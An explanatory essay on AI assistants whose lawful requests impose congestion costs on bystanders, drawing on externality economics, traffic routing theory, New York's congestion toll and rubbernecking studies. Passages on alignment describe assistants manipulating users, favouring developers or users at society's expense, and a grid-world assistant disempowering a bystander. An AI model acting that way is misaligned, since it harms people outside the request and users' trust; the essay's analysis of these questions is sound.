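# AI assistants and user requests that impose costs on bystanders

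## The assistant, the user and the bystander

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers a user's requests or acts on the user's behalf. Some lawful, well-meant requests still make things worse for other people. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car might ask it to slow down so that she can look at a crash on the far side of a busy motorway. Nobody there needs her help, and the speed she asks for is legal. But when the car slows, the cars behind it have to brake too, and drivers who never heard the request each lose a few seconds.

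Experts on automated driving want cars to serve their passengers' goals without hindering traffic. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert wanted the car to fit its route and driving style to the passenger's preferences, while another warned that unnecessary stops and excessive yielding would disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. These aims conflict when the passenger's goal would itself hinder traffic.

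The car counts as an assistant even on a fairly demanding definition. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length report from Google DeepMind, reserves the term for artificial agents with a natural-language interface that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. A car that takes spoken requests fits this definition, and so does a chatbot that books restaurants. A bystander is anyone who is affected by a request but neither made it nor agreed to it, which includes the drivers behind the car. One of those drivers may well be the user of her own self-driving car, but she is still a bystander to the request made three cars ahead.

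Research on assistants and third parties has mostly examined problems other than the crowding of shared resources. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but end up involving other people. It sorts 118 separate instances of risk into five groups: confusing who is speaking, passing one person's information to another, mishandling group plans, obeying the wrong person, and disrupting the social life around the assistant. None of the groups is about crowding, and the closest point is a warning, from a study of workplace agents, that too many requests from an AI system create extra work for colleagues. The review's search terms may partly explain the gap, since they included "bystander" and "shared account" but nothing for congestion.

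### Externalities and congestible resources

The drivers' lost seconds are an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who are not party to it. Pollution is the standard example. *Externalities* (Helbling, 2017) explains that a polluter considers only its own costs and profits and leaves out the health bills and lost tourism that others bear. The social cost of production is then higher than the private cost, so the polluter produces too much. The passenger's private cost of looking is a few seconds of her own time, which is negligible to her.

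*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that economists have no single agreed definition of an externality, and the wording matters in borderline cases. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses the term when an AI system affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Under that definition, there would be no externality if the passenger paid the drivers behind her or got their consent, but she can do neither at motorway speed.

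What carries the cost from her to them is the road. A road is a congestible resource, something shared that gets worse for everyone as more people use it at once. The phrase comes from writing about the early commercial internet, where MacKie-Mason and Varian (1994), in *Pricing Congestible Network Resources*, applied it to file servers, routers and websites. They write X for total use, K for capacity and

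Y = X / K

for utilization, and let delay depend on Y. Double the traffic and the capacity together and nobody waits any longer than before. The same request can therefore cost others a good deal at half past eight in the morning and nothing at four, when the road is empty. The crash case has a small twist, since the passenger adds no car to X. In heavy traffic a slow car lowers K for a while, because fewer cars get past the spot each minute, and Y goes up all the same.

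People can impose costs on others without ill will. MacKie-Mason and Varian assume only that people weigh their own costs and benefits and ignore the delay they cause everyone else. Internalizing an externality means making whoever decides take account of the costs that fall on others. For MacKie-Mason and Varian, a price does this by making the user face the costs she imposes. Korinek and Balwit use the word for making sure that an AI system itself considers the costs and benefits to everyone else. The term therefore covers both a toll that a passenger pays and a self-driving car that considers the drivers behind it before braking. People who agree that a cost should be internalized may still disagree about much else, including whether the user or the AI should take account of it.

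### Where the problem stops

The case is different if the passenger intends harm. Suppose the driver behind has been tailgating her and she asks the car to brake hard to frighten him. The car can refuse because the purpose is to harm him, without estimating any queue. For such requests, commentators often propose John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Gabriel and colleagues state roughly as letting people use AI as they wish so long as they do not use it to harm others. They read Mill as using "harm" to mean injuring particular people or setting back important interests in which they have rights. The principle rules out frightening the tailgater, but it gives little help with the much harder question of whether a stranger has a right to twelve seconds of his morning.

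Or suppose she asks the car to play footage of the crash, which will keep her awake for a week. This request harms the person who made it, whereas in the crash case looking does her no harm. An argument about the footage would concern paternalism, meaning how far an assistant should protect someone from her own wishes, and it would be the same if she were alone on the road.

Two passengers in one car, one who wants to look and one who wants to get home, raise yet another difficulty. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, study an assistant that takes instructions from several people at once. In one of their scenarios a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. They describe the assistant's task as choosing the action *a* that maximizes

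Σ wᵢ Uᵢ(*a*)

where Uᵢ is how well the action serves user *i* and wᵢ is the priority that user gets, within rules about authority and access to information. The 26 models they tested often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed. That is a real problem, but everyone in the sum is a user. The driver three cars back has given no instruction and holds no rank, and there is no U for him.

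Economists disagree about the remaining boundary, which is whether losses caused by price changes count as externalities. For example, an assistant buys the last ticket to a concert, and someone else who wanted it now has to pay a reseller more. Jean-Jacques Laffont's dictionary definition, repeated in a Cato Institute article, excludes such losses because an externality does "not work through the price system". The reasoning is that a higher price moves money from buyers to sellers and destroys nothing. The purchase leaves the number of seats unchanged, whereas nobody gains the minutes that drivers lose in a queue. But where markets are incomplete, the gains and losses from a price change need not cancel, and Korinek and Balwit do count falling wages from automation as a "pecuniary" externality. Still, price effects raise questions about who should be richer that a crowded road does not,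 and mixing the two would make both harder to follow.

Buying a ticket can also harm bystanders through congestion, which is distinct from the price and scarcity that leave some fans disappointed. Gabriel and Manzini (2024), in *The ethics of advanced AI assistants*, a short summary of the longer report, imagine thousands of assistants trying to book the same service at once and perhaps crashing the system. The load on the booking site hurts even people who came to buy something else.

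### Direct and social alignment

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals we want it to pursue, but Korinek and Balwit complain that writers on the subject seldom say who "we" are. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of how this affects others, from social alignment, in which it pursues goals that take account of everyone it affects.

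Korinek and Balwit use two main examples to distinguish failures of direct alignment from failures of social alignment. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and its hiring decisions are biased. Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and does not change course. Outsiders suffer in both cases, but Ted's is a direct failure because the program did something he was trying to avoid, while Mark's is a social failure because the recommender did what he wanted. In a second version of Mark's case, he is dismayed by the polarization, and Korinek and Balwit classify it as a direct failure because he gave the system too narrow a goal.

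Suppose a passenger asks her self-driving car to slow down so she can look at something, and a queue forms behind it. If she would be sorry to learn about the queue, a car that slows without telling her has served her badly by her own standards, and mentioning the traffic might be enough. The case is harder if she knows about the queue and still wants to look. A car that obeys her is then directly aligned, but it still holds up the people behind her.

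Social alignment asks for the balance between benefits and externalities that society would choose. Korinek and Balwit say that cutting all externalities to zero is not necessarily desirable, and they give the example of two companies whose AI systems take market share from each other. Each company imposes large losses on its rival, but society permits this because consumers gain. Often, however, society has not chosen a balance. No general method turns many people's preferences into one consistent ranking of all the options, so Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ranking, in which nearly everybody prefers A to B and A to C while B and C stay unranked. On the motorway, nearly everybody would put letting an ambulance through above letting a passenger look. I doubt there is any such agreement about a ten-second look against two minutes of delay spread over forty drivers. Where people disagree,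 Korinek and Balwit allow that they may at least agree to let operators decide, and sometimes the choice will be contentious.

They also distinguish two ways society can impose a norm. It can bind the operator and rely on the operator to pass the norm on to the AI system, or it can bind the system directly. They think binding the system directly is increasingly important, because some operators ignore norms and others cannot get their systems to follow them.

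Some experimental evidence suggests that a directly aligned assistant will hurt bystanders without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team can no longer organize its own work. To measure such losses, the researchers built small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, some movable boxes and an assistant trained to help only the user. They measured the bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much a person's own actions affect what happens next. In 27 to 96 per cent of 400 random layouts, the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random, depending on what the assistant could do and how they trained it.

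Both extremes came from the same, most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts when it worked towards the user's inferred goal, and in 27 per cent when it tried to keep the user's options open. The objective therefore mattered more than capability did. In a further trial, the assistant maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the bystander now gained empowerment in 52 per cent and saw no significant change in the others. As one would expect, the user earned significantly less reward. These results come from five-by-five grids, and empowerment there means influence over the next three moves, which is very different from minutes in a queue.

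### User, developer and society

Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and note that these could be different parties. In the car example they are different, since the passenger gives the order and a company wrote the software. This distinction matters for assistants, so Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes both users and non-users.

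On their account, an assistant is misaligned when it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. It may favour itself over the user or society, for instance by manipulating the user, or it may favour the developer over either of them. It may also favour the user over society, and they explicitly include negative externalities in this case. Or it may favour society over the user, by unduly limiting her freedom for the sake of a collective goal. They add two simpler failures, in which the assistant harms the user or society and nobody benefits.

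The passenger's request falls between two of these. A car that always slows may favour her at the expense of the drivers behind, and a car that never does may restrict her for a collective goal that hardly merits it. The judgement depends on what counts as "disproportionately", and Gabriel and colleagues do not offer a formula for that. They want principles that come out of a fair public process, and they doubt that weighing one person's benefit against another's harm is always the right method, since people also have rights. They do not ask for strict impartiality, because they think the idea of an assistant presumably allows some partiality towards its user. But they also list, among the reasons why misalignment is likely, the risk that developers will put users ahead of non-users, "especially in cases where the risk of harm is sufficiently diffuse", as it is when each driver in a line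 loses a few seconds.

When a lawful request doesn't harm the user but harms others through a shared resource, who should take that harm into account? The passenger might do it herself, or leave it to the car. The company that built the car might do it in advance for all its passengers, or a road authority might do it for everyone by setting a charge or a limit.

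## What one more user costs everyone else on a crowded road

Anyone taking the other drivers into account needs a rough idea of how much a request delays them. Economists estimate this by calculating how much total travel time rises when one more car joins the road.

Say that q cars use a road in the same hour and that each needs c(q) minutes, where c rises as the road fills. Together they spend q·c(q) minutes travelling. Differentiating with respect to q gives the time that one more car adds:

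c(q) + q·c′(q)

The new driver bears c(q) herself. The other term, q·c′(q), is the marginal external cost, the total extra cost that one more use puts on all other users. Here, that is c′(q) extra minutes for each of the q drivers already on the road.

On a road with q cars, a trip might take c(q) = 10 + 0.01q minutes. The trip takes ten minutes when the road is empty, and each car adds 0.01 minutes, or 0.6 seconds, to everyone's journey. With 1,000 cars, the trip takes 20 minutes. One more driver spends about 20 minutes on the road herself and delays the others by a total of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 minutes. At four in the morning, with 20 cars on the road, she would delay the others by a total of 12 seconds, a fiftieth as much.

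On real roads the cost rises less evenly. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) estimates how speed varies with the density of cars at the main entrances to central Manhattan. On a road that is nearly free-flowing or thoroughly jammed, removing a tenth of the cars would probably leave speeds unchanged. In between is a range of densities where speed falls steeply as cars are added, so removing a few speeds everybody up. When New York began to charge drivers for entering the centre, density changed by similar amounts in the Holland Tunnel and on the Queensboro Bridge, but the change in speed was more than 5 miles an hour larger on the bridge. To estimate the cost of a passenger's request, a car would therefore need data on how close that particular road was to jamming, as well as the number of vehicles nearby.

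### How large a charge should be

Drivers who weigh only their own time will make some trips that take more of people's time than they are worth. Suppose the keenest driver on the road above would accept a 40-minute trip, and each further driver would accept 0.02 minutes less than the one before. Drivers keep joining until there are 1,000 cars, when the trip takes 20 minutes and is just worth it to the last driver. But that last trip takes 30 minutes of people's time in total, including the delay to other drivers, and is worth only 20 minutes to the person making it.

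The best number of cars is 750. At that number, the last trip is worth 25 minutes and takes 25 minutes in total: 17.5 of the driver's own time and 7.5 of delay to everyone else. A congestion charge is a fee set to match the cost that one more use puts on other users, so here it should equal the money value of 7.5 minutes. Charging for the full 10 minutes would be too much, because the charge itself reduces traffic and so lowers the cost it is meant to match. The 750 remaining drivers still slow each other down, but their trips are worth the delay.

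### Pigou's two roads

Textbooks usually trace the congestion charge to Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist who in 1920 described two roads between the same two places. Without a tax, drivers spread out until both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts from the crowded road to the other might greatly help the drivers who stayed and barely slow traffic on the other road, so a well-chosen tax on the crowded road could leave people better off.

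According to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, Pigou was making a different point. He wanted to show that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much even without externalities, and he was wrong about that. Knight (1924), in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, replied that a private owner of the better road would charge for it, and that the most profitable charge would also limit use to the socially best level. On this view, the road is overused because nobody owns it, an idea that Ronald Coase later developed into a general argument about property rights and bargaining. But Knight's result depends on drivers having an uncrowded alternative. The owner of the only bridge in town could charge much more than the cost of the delay each car causes.

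Pigou dropped the road example from later editions of his book. Transport economists took it up in the 1950s, and McDonald suggests they may have done so because a widely used collection had reprinted Knight's article.

Pigou gave no numbers, but in later versions of his example the long road always takes an hour, and the short road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers choose it. The short road never takes more than an hour, so everyone chooses it, and it takes an hour. If half the drivers took the long road instead, they would still need an hour, but the rest would need only half an hour, and the average would fall to 3/4 of an hour. No other split does better, because the average is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2.

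Selfish choice therefore takes a third more total time than the best split. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that this is the worst possible result when the delay on each road rises linearly with traffic. Drivers who each pick their own fastest route then spend at most 4/3 of the smallest possible total time, however large or complex the network.

The straight-line bound fails when delay rises steeply with traffic. If the short road takes x¹⁰⁰ hours, it stays fast until nearly every driver is on it. Diverting one driver in twenty would cut the average from an hour to under four minutes, but no driver has a reason to switch. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio has no upper limit with such curves, though they also prove that selfish drivers never do worse than a perfectly coordinated system carrying twice the traffic. Actual cities seem to fall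 well below the straight-line bound. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22, and the true ratio is probably lower because the estimate was of an upper bound on it.

These ratios compare different ways of routing a fixed number of cars, so they don't measure the waste from trips people shouldn't make. On the single road with 1,000 drivers, the ratio is exactly 1 because there is no other route, even though 250 of the trips cost more than they are worth.

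### Navigation assistants

Roughgarden and Tardos note that the same result occurs when software, rather than the drivers themselves, picks the quickest path for each traveller given current delays. A navigation assistant that gives every user the fastest route is directly aligned with each of them, and on Pigou's roads it sends them all down the short one. Each user gets the route she asked for, but half of them could have had a trip half as long without lengthening anyone else's.

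An assistant could avoid this by ranking routes by the user's own travel time plus the delay she adds for other drivers. The short road then scores x + x = 2x and the long road scores 1, so the two tie when half the drivers are on each. If every driver minimizes this sum, total travel time is as low as possible on any network where each road's total delay is a convex function of its traffic, a result that Roughgarden and Tardos credit to work from the 1950s and 1960s.

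No driver in that split has a longer trip than before. But every driver on the long road could now save nearly half an hour by switching to a rival assistant that looks only for the fastest route. If enough of them switch, the short road fills up again and the gain disappears. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) examines compromises between giving each driver her fastest route and minimizing total travel time. These would reduce the temptation to switch, but only experiments can show how much sacrifice real drivers will accept.

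Better information can even make every user worse off. In an example due to Dietrich Braess, drivers choose between two routes, each with a highway that always takes one hour and a bridge that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who cross it. Half the drivers take each route, and every trip lasts an hour and a half. Then a shortcut opens that lets drivers cross both bridges and skip both highways. No driver can save time by avoiding it, whatever the others do, so all of them take it, and every trip now lasts two hours. An assistant that tells all its users about a little-known back street could have much the same effect as opening that shortcut.

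### Vickrey's bottleneck

The formula q·c′(q) treats an hour's traffic as a single quantity. In 1969, the economist William Vickrey asked how people choose when to travel if they all have to pass through the same bottleneck.

Suppose 3,000 commuters want to drive across a bridge by nine o'clock. Nobody is willing to be late, and people mind a minute of being early half as much as a minute of queueing. The bridge lets through 50 cars a minute, so cars cross from eight until nine. The first driver meets no queue but arrives an hour early, which is as bad for her as 30 minutes of queueing. The last driver arrives exactly on time. If she waited less than 30 minutes, others would switch to her slot, so the queue grows until she waits that long. Everyone in between is equally badly off, through some mix of waiting and arriving early. The average wait is 15 minutes, so together the drivers spend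 750 hours queueing every morning.

Suppose crossing the bridge carried a fee that started at zero at eight and rose steadily until, at nine, it equaled the value of 30 minutes in the queue. Drivers would cross at the same moments as before, but they would leave home later and not have to wait. Each would bear the same total cost, with the fee replacing the wait, and the value of the 750 hours lost to queuing would be collected as revenue instead. A flat fee all morning would not shorten this queue unless it put some people off driving, because it would give nobody a reason to cross at a different time.

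Real charges change in steps, and drivers respond to the steps. New York's toll is four times higher from five in the morning on weekdays than it is overnight. *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), by the MTA, the transit authority that collects the toll, found that the hour before five was the only one in which more vehicles entered than before the toll began. Slides by the Citizens Budget Commission, a New York research group, in the Transportation Research Board's *New York City Congestion Pricing* (2026) show persistent spikes in entries just before five and again at nine in the evening, when the price drops. *Behavioral Responses to Time-Varying Congestion Pricing* (Pandit, 2025) found a shift of 5.75 per cent around five on weekdays but none at the other boundaries. It tracked activity at businesses instead of counting vehicles, which may be why the evening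 spike doesn't appear. Some drivers are timing their trips to avoid the higher price, which is a cruder response than the even spread that Vickrey's rising fee would produce.

### New York since January 2025

Vickrey proposed charging drivers in Manhattan in the 1950s, and the city began doing so on January 5, 2025. Drivers with an electronic tag pay $9 a day to enter the streets south of 60th Street at peak times. Taxi passengers pay 75 cents a trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. The federal government tried to withdraw its approval, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful. *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (Nessen, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the same administration was offering $100 million in grants that other large cities could use for their own tolls.

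In the first two months of the toll, average peak speeds in the zone rose 18 per cent, from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour, but traffic in most other American cities also sped up that winter. To estimate how New York's traffic would have moved without the toll, Cook and colleagues combined data from other large cities, weighted to match New York's traffic before the toll. The first version of their study used Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, and put the toll's effect at 15 per cent. The current version, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026), is the strongest study of the toll so far. It estimates that the toll raised speeds in the zone by 11 per cent overall, 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that. The researchers think some drivers came back once they learned that the roads were faster. The traffic data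 come from Google Maps trips, and several of the researchers work at Google. The method also relies on the assumption that nothing else peculiar to New York changed its traffic at the same time.

The transit authority's figures are simple comparisons over time. In its report, entries from January to October 2025 were about 11 per cent below a baseline, driving within the zone was down 7.1 per cent and peak speeds were up 4.6 per cent on the year before. The authority built the baseline from counts taken on one October Wednesday in 2022 and another in 2023, which it scaled for other months using traffic on bridges and tunnels. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the records, but an error in the October counts would carry through the whole year. The report also does not use other cities for comparison, so its speed figure combines the effect of the toll with the effects of anything else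 that changed traffic in 2025.

Other measures of speed look worse. The Citizens Budget Commission found that taxi and ride-hail trips made entirely within the zone averaged 8.50 miles an hour in 2025, up from 8.45 in 2024. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public records, reports that the city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds has since fallen to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in the city's open data. These figures are consistent with an 11 per cent gain, because traffic might have become even slower without the toll, but a passenger in a Manhattan taxi may not have noticed any improvement.

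The number of vehicles entering the area is still falling. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, a drop of about 17,000 vehicles a day. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell 7 per cent, while those by taxis and ride-hail cars, which pay much less, rose 2 per cent. SparkyData cautions that fewer entries don't necessarily mean less congestion. Entries have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis slowed during the 2010s. Speed also depends on how far vehicles drive once inside and how much street space they have.

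#### Roads outside the zone

Before the toll began, most economists in one survey were unsure whether it would push traffic onto roads just outside the zone. To check, Cook and colleagues worked out what share of the drivers on each stretch of road had been going to or from the zone. Speeds rose by 6.4 per cent where that share was 80 to 100 per cent, and still rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent on highways and main roads where it was under 20 per cent. The 2025 version of their paper found a 2.5 per cent slowdown in the Bronx, but with more months of data they report little sign of slowdowns anywhere.

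Prajapati (2026), in *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes*, finds instead that traffic on the East River bridges rose by 25 per cent. The comparison group is a problem, because Prajapati measured streets in the zone against Manhattan streets north of 60th Street, which the toll also affects. If drivers divert to those streets, traffic there rises and the comparison overstates the toll's effect. That may help to explain why the paper estimates a fall in traffic of 40 to 45 per cent inside the zone, about four times the official figure. The transit authority also recorded morning speeds 15 per cent higher on the Brooklyn Bridge and 28 per cent higher on the Williamsburg Bridge, which is hard to reconcile with a 25 per cent rise in traffic.

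Clearer roads also help ambulance patients, who have more at stake than commuters. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* uses about 1.6 million emergency incidents to compare ambulance journeys on either side of 60th Street, before and after the toll. Travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent, with little sign of delays moving to neighbouring areas. At around the same time, the fire department told crews to use the nearest hospital, which might have shortened journeys anyway. Comparing incidents close to the boundary helps separate that effect from the toll's, provided the instruction affected both sides of the street equally.

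The toll has changed air quality less than traffic. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a statement for the toll's first anniversary, reported that pollution in the zone had fallen 22 per cent. The city's health department later concluded that the toll had made no real difference to air quality (Warren, 2026, *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds*), and Cook and colleagues detected no effect on fine particles either. The health department also found no increase in pollution beside highways outside the zone, where planners had expected diverted trucks to raise it.

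#### Older charges elsewhere

New York's record is short, but other cities have charged for longer. In their 2025 review of earlier research, Cook and colleagues report that traffic, pollution and accidents in central London fell after charging began in 2003, and that studies of Stockholm and Milan found similar relief on downtown roads. The evidence on surrounding roads is mixed. In London, traffic also fell on free roads leading into the centre, but in Milan it rose on roads drivers could use to avoid the charge. New York's good results outside the zone may therefore be partly due to its road layout and the quality of its subway, and another city shouldn't count on similar ones.

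Stockholm is also known for how quickly residents came to support the charge. Only 36 per cent did before it started, and 66 per cent did a year later. In New York, support for the toll was at 29 per cent in the month before it began. One explanation for why people warm to a charge is that they find it hard to picture how traffic will settle until they have driven on the emptier roads.

### Who bears the charge

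Critics have long argued that congestion charges burden poorer drivers, and nine dollars does matter more to a cleaner than to a surgeon. The example of the road with 1,000 cars gives the critics some support, because the ideal charge leaves every driver there worse off before anyone spends the revenue. The 750 who keep driving each save 2.5 minutes but pay a charge worth 7.5 minutes of their time, and the other 250 lose a trip they wanted to make.

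The usual reply is that the revenue can be refunded. It comes to 750 × 7.5 = 5,625 minutes' worth. Shared equally among the original 1,000 drivers, whether or not they still drive, that is about 5.6 minutes' worth each. Nobody lost more than 5 minutes' worth, so everyone would come out ahead if a minute were worth the same money to everybody. But a minute is worth more money to some people than to others. The surgeon may gladly pay to save a few minutes and gain even without a refund, while the cleaner is more likely to stop driving. An equal refund would help the cleaner more in proportion to her income, but only if she actually receives it.

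New York uses its toll revenue, $578 million in 2025, to support $15 billion of investment in public transport rather than sending out refunds. That money helps people who take the subway, including many who are too poor to own a car, but does much less for a night-shift worker with no convenient train. Low-income drivers who apply can get half off the toll after their first ten trips in a month. In the first version of their study, Cook and colleagues found that trips into the zone became 8 to 9 per cent faster from neighbourhoods at every income level. The overall benefit is still unequal, because everyone pays roughly the same toll and some can afford it much more easily.

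Drivers in New York did better as a group than the simple road example would lead us to expect. In a revised version of the 2025 paper, Cook and colleagues estimate that drivers gained at least $14.3 million a week, not counting any benefit from the revenue. Most of that gain went to people driving outside the zone, who paid nothing and saved a little time on each of many trips. Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* puts the total time saved at 461,000 hours a week. These spillovers make the toll look good on average, but they also mean that much of the benefit goes to drivers who don't pay it.

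Another complaint is that the toll charges the wrong people. A taxi takes up about as much road as any other car, but *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing* (Ostrovsky and Yang, 2025) argues that the toll falls far more heavily on people driving their own cars than on passengers in taxis and ride-hail cars. Ostrovsky and Yang think this is unfair and also makes the toll less effective, since private drivers are a minority of the traffic in the zone.

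Charles Komanoff, a policy analyst who spoke at the Transportation Research Board's event, would replace the per-trip fees with a charge for each minute in the zone. Taxis would pay 15 cents a minute and app-based cars 30 cents, including the older surcharges they already pay. Using his own traffic model, he estimates that this would raise the same revenue and lift the gain in speed from 4.3 to 6.4 per cent, more than the planned rise in the car toll to $12 in 2028 would achieve. He suggests that other cities could start with fleets that already report their movements, and lists self-driving cars among the candidates.

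If a passenger asks her car to slow down for a look at a crash, a per-minute fee would charge her more, while a daily entry toll would not. But she would pay only for her own extra seconds in the zone, and most of the delay from her request falls on the people behind her.

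## Rubbernecking: a short look and a long queue

Rubbernecking, or slowing down to look at a crash or other roadside event, can jam a road even when all its lanes are open. When a truck accident closed the northbound side of Interstate 5 near San Diego, traffic there backed up for about five miles. The southbound side lost no lanes, but its queue reached about eight miles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Look, Honey, a Crash’ From Nosy Drivers Clogs Southbound Lanes Too*.

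The best-known explanation comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *On the Ecology of Micromotives* (1971), which describes commuters who crawl for ten minutes towards a crash on the other side of the divider. When a driver finally reaches it, the road ahead of her is clear. She can't get the ten minutes back, and a look takes only ten seconds, so she looks. This delays each of about sixty drivers behind her by ten seconds, or ten minutes in total. Of her own ten minutes, she spent ten seconds looking and nine minutes and fifty seconds waiting while the 59 drivers ahead of her looked.

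Only the driver at the front can make the queue move faster, but her own wait has just ended. The drivers behind would pay her to keep going, but they have no way to make the offer. Schelling calls this a bad result "because there is no bargain". Sometimes the wreck has already gone, and drivers are searching for whatever the people ahead seemed to be looking at.

Schelling thinks the drivers might vote overwhelmingly for a rule against slowing down. He allows that it might not suit a few people, who would have stayed in line out of curiosity even if they could have taken a fast bypass. The first drivers to arrive would also lose from the rule, because they can look without waiting, before any queue has formed. They would have reason to support it only if they had to vote before knowing their place in line.

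Schelling's figure of ten seconds is illustrative, and the argument works just as well with shorter looks. Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes a version in which 300 drivers slow down by three seconds each and create a 15-minute delay. Schelling returned to the subject in his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, and traffic engineers measured the delay caused by real looks some decades later.

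### A queue filmed from the air

On 6 June 2007, a van rolled over on the A1 motorway near Apeldoorn, in the Netherlands, and came to rest on the strip between the two carriageways. A team from Delft University of Technology, which had been waiting at a traffic control centre for an incident nearby, flew a helicopter to the scene and photographed the traffic 15 times a second from about 400 metres up. The team's paper, *Microscopic Traffic Behaviour near Incidents*, by Knoop, van Zuylen and Hoogendoorn, reports that drivers going the other way formed a queue with its front beside the van, although both their lanes were clear.

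These drivers slowed until they reached the point with the best view, then sped up. About 1,230 cars an hour got through each lane, 66 per cent of the 1,875 that normally leave a queue on a Dutch motorway. A car passed every 2.9 seconds instead of every 1.9, so the average driver held up the queue by about one second.

If each car adds one second of delay, a driver with 600 cars ahead of her in the same lane waits ten minutes longer. Zeckhauser (1989), in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling*, credits Schelling with the observation that drivers who each slow down almost imperceptibly can cause a massive tie-up. The Apeldoorn figures fit that description better than they fit a ten-second stare.

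Drivers at the front of the queue hold it up by leaving long gaps, not simply by driving slowly. Cars in the lane nearer the van averaged about 14 miles an hour, against 17 in the other lane. But the nearer lane let through 1,440 cars an hour and the other only 1,020, because drivers in the nearer lane followed each other more closely. Most of them kept about two seconds behind the car in front, which is close to normal, while a smaller group left about four seconds. A minority of very distracted drivers may therefore have caused much of the delay in that lane.

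Knoop, Hoogendoorn and van Zuylen (2008), in *Capacity Reduction at Incidents*, also counted cars in helicopter footage of two accidents, but estimated a larger loss. They concluded that rubbernecking halves the capacity of the road in the opposite direction, compared with the number of cars it can carry before any queue forms. Roads usually lose about a tenth of that capacity as soon as traffic jams, whatever the cause, so part of the loss they measured would have occurred in any queue. The loss of a third is therefore a better measure of the effect of the crash itself.

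### How often a crash causes a queue on the other side

Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams (2009), in *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*, searched seven months of records from five stretches of three-lane Dutch motorway and found 29 rubbernecking queues that they could measure. On average, the flow out of each queue was 31 per cent lower than what the same spot would normally discharge, which they estimated from traffic in the ten days before and after.

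That average is probably slightly too high, because the sample includes only crashes that caused a queue. A crash that removes half of a road's capacity will cause a queue even in moderate traffic, while one that removes a tenth will do so only when the road is nearly full. The sample therefore contains too many of the worst cases, and the researchers estimate the resulting bias at around five percentage points.

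Only 7 per cent of the incidents checked caused a rubbernecking queue. Rubbernecking can still greatly reduce a road's capacity without causing a queue, because most roads have capacity to spare most of the time. Suppose a three-lane road can carry 6,000 cars an hour, and a crash on the other side cuts that by 31 per cent, to 4,140. If 3,500 cars arrive an hour, no queue forms. If 5,000 arrive, the queue grows by 860 cars an hour.

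Masinick and Teng (2004), in *An Analysis on the Impact of Rubbernecking on Urban Freeway Traffic*, found a slightly higher share in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia. For 840 crashes in 2000, they plotted readings from road sensors that record how much of the time a vehicle is above them, then judged by eye whether the readings had jumped after the crash. In 102 cases (12 per cent), traffic in the opposite direction was visibly affected. They acknowledge that someone else might have judged some of the plots differently.

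For the 84 crashes that affected traffic on both sides, the Virginia study estimated the delay in the opposite direction by comparing how many cars had passed the sensors before and after the crash site. The delay averaged 107 vehicle-hours, equivalent to 107 cars each losing an hour, and ranged from 3.6 to 590. Capacity fell by an average of 12.7 per cent, much less than in the Netherlands. Different thresholds may explain some of the gap. The Virginia study included cases with any visible rise in the sensor readings, whereas the Dutch study required slow traffic before the crash site and free-flowing traffic after it.

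The largest of these studies suggests that the typical crash causes very little delay on the other side. Chung and Recker (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Analysis of Traffic Congestion Caused by Rubbernecking at Freeway Accidents*, examined six freeways in Orange County, California. To separate the effect of a crash from the usual rush-hour congestion, they compared speeds in the opposite direction in each five-minute interval after the crash with speeds on the same stretch at the same time and day of the week throughout the year. They had enough data to estimate the delay for 2,394 of 6,182 crashes. The median delay was 2.87 vehicle-hours and the maximum was 1,445, while 27 per cent caused no delay. Some of the biggest delays must be underestimates, because in 18 per cent of cases the congestion outlasted the four-hour limit of the analysis or spread beyond the working sensors.

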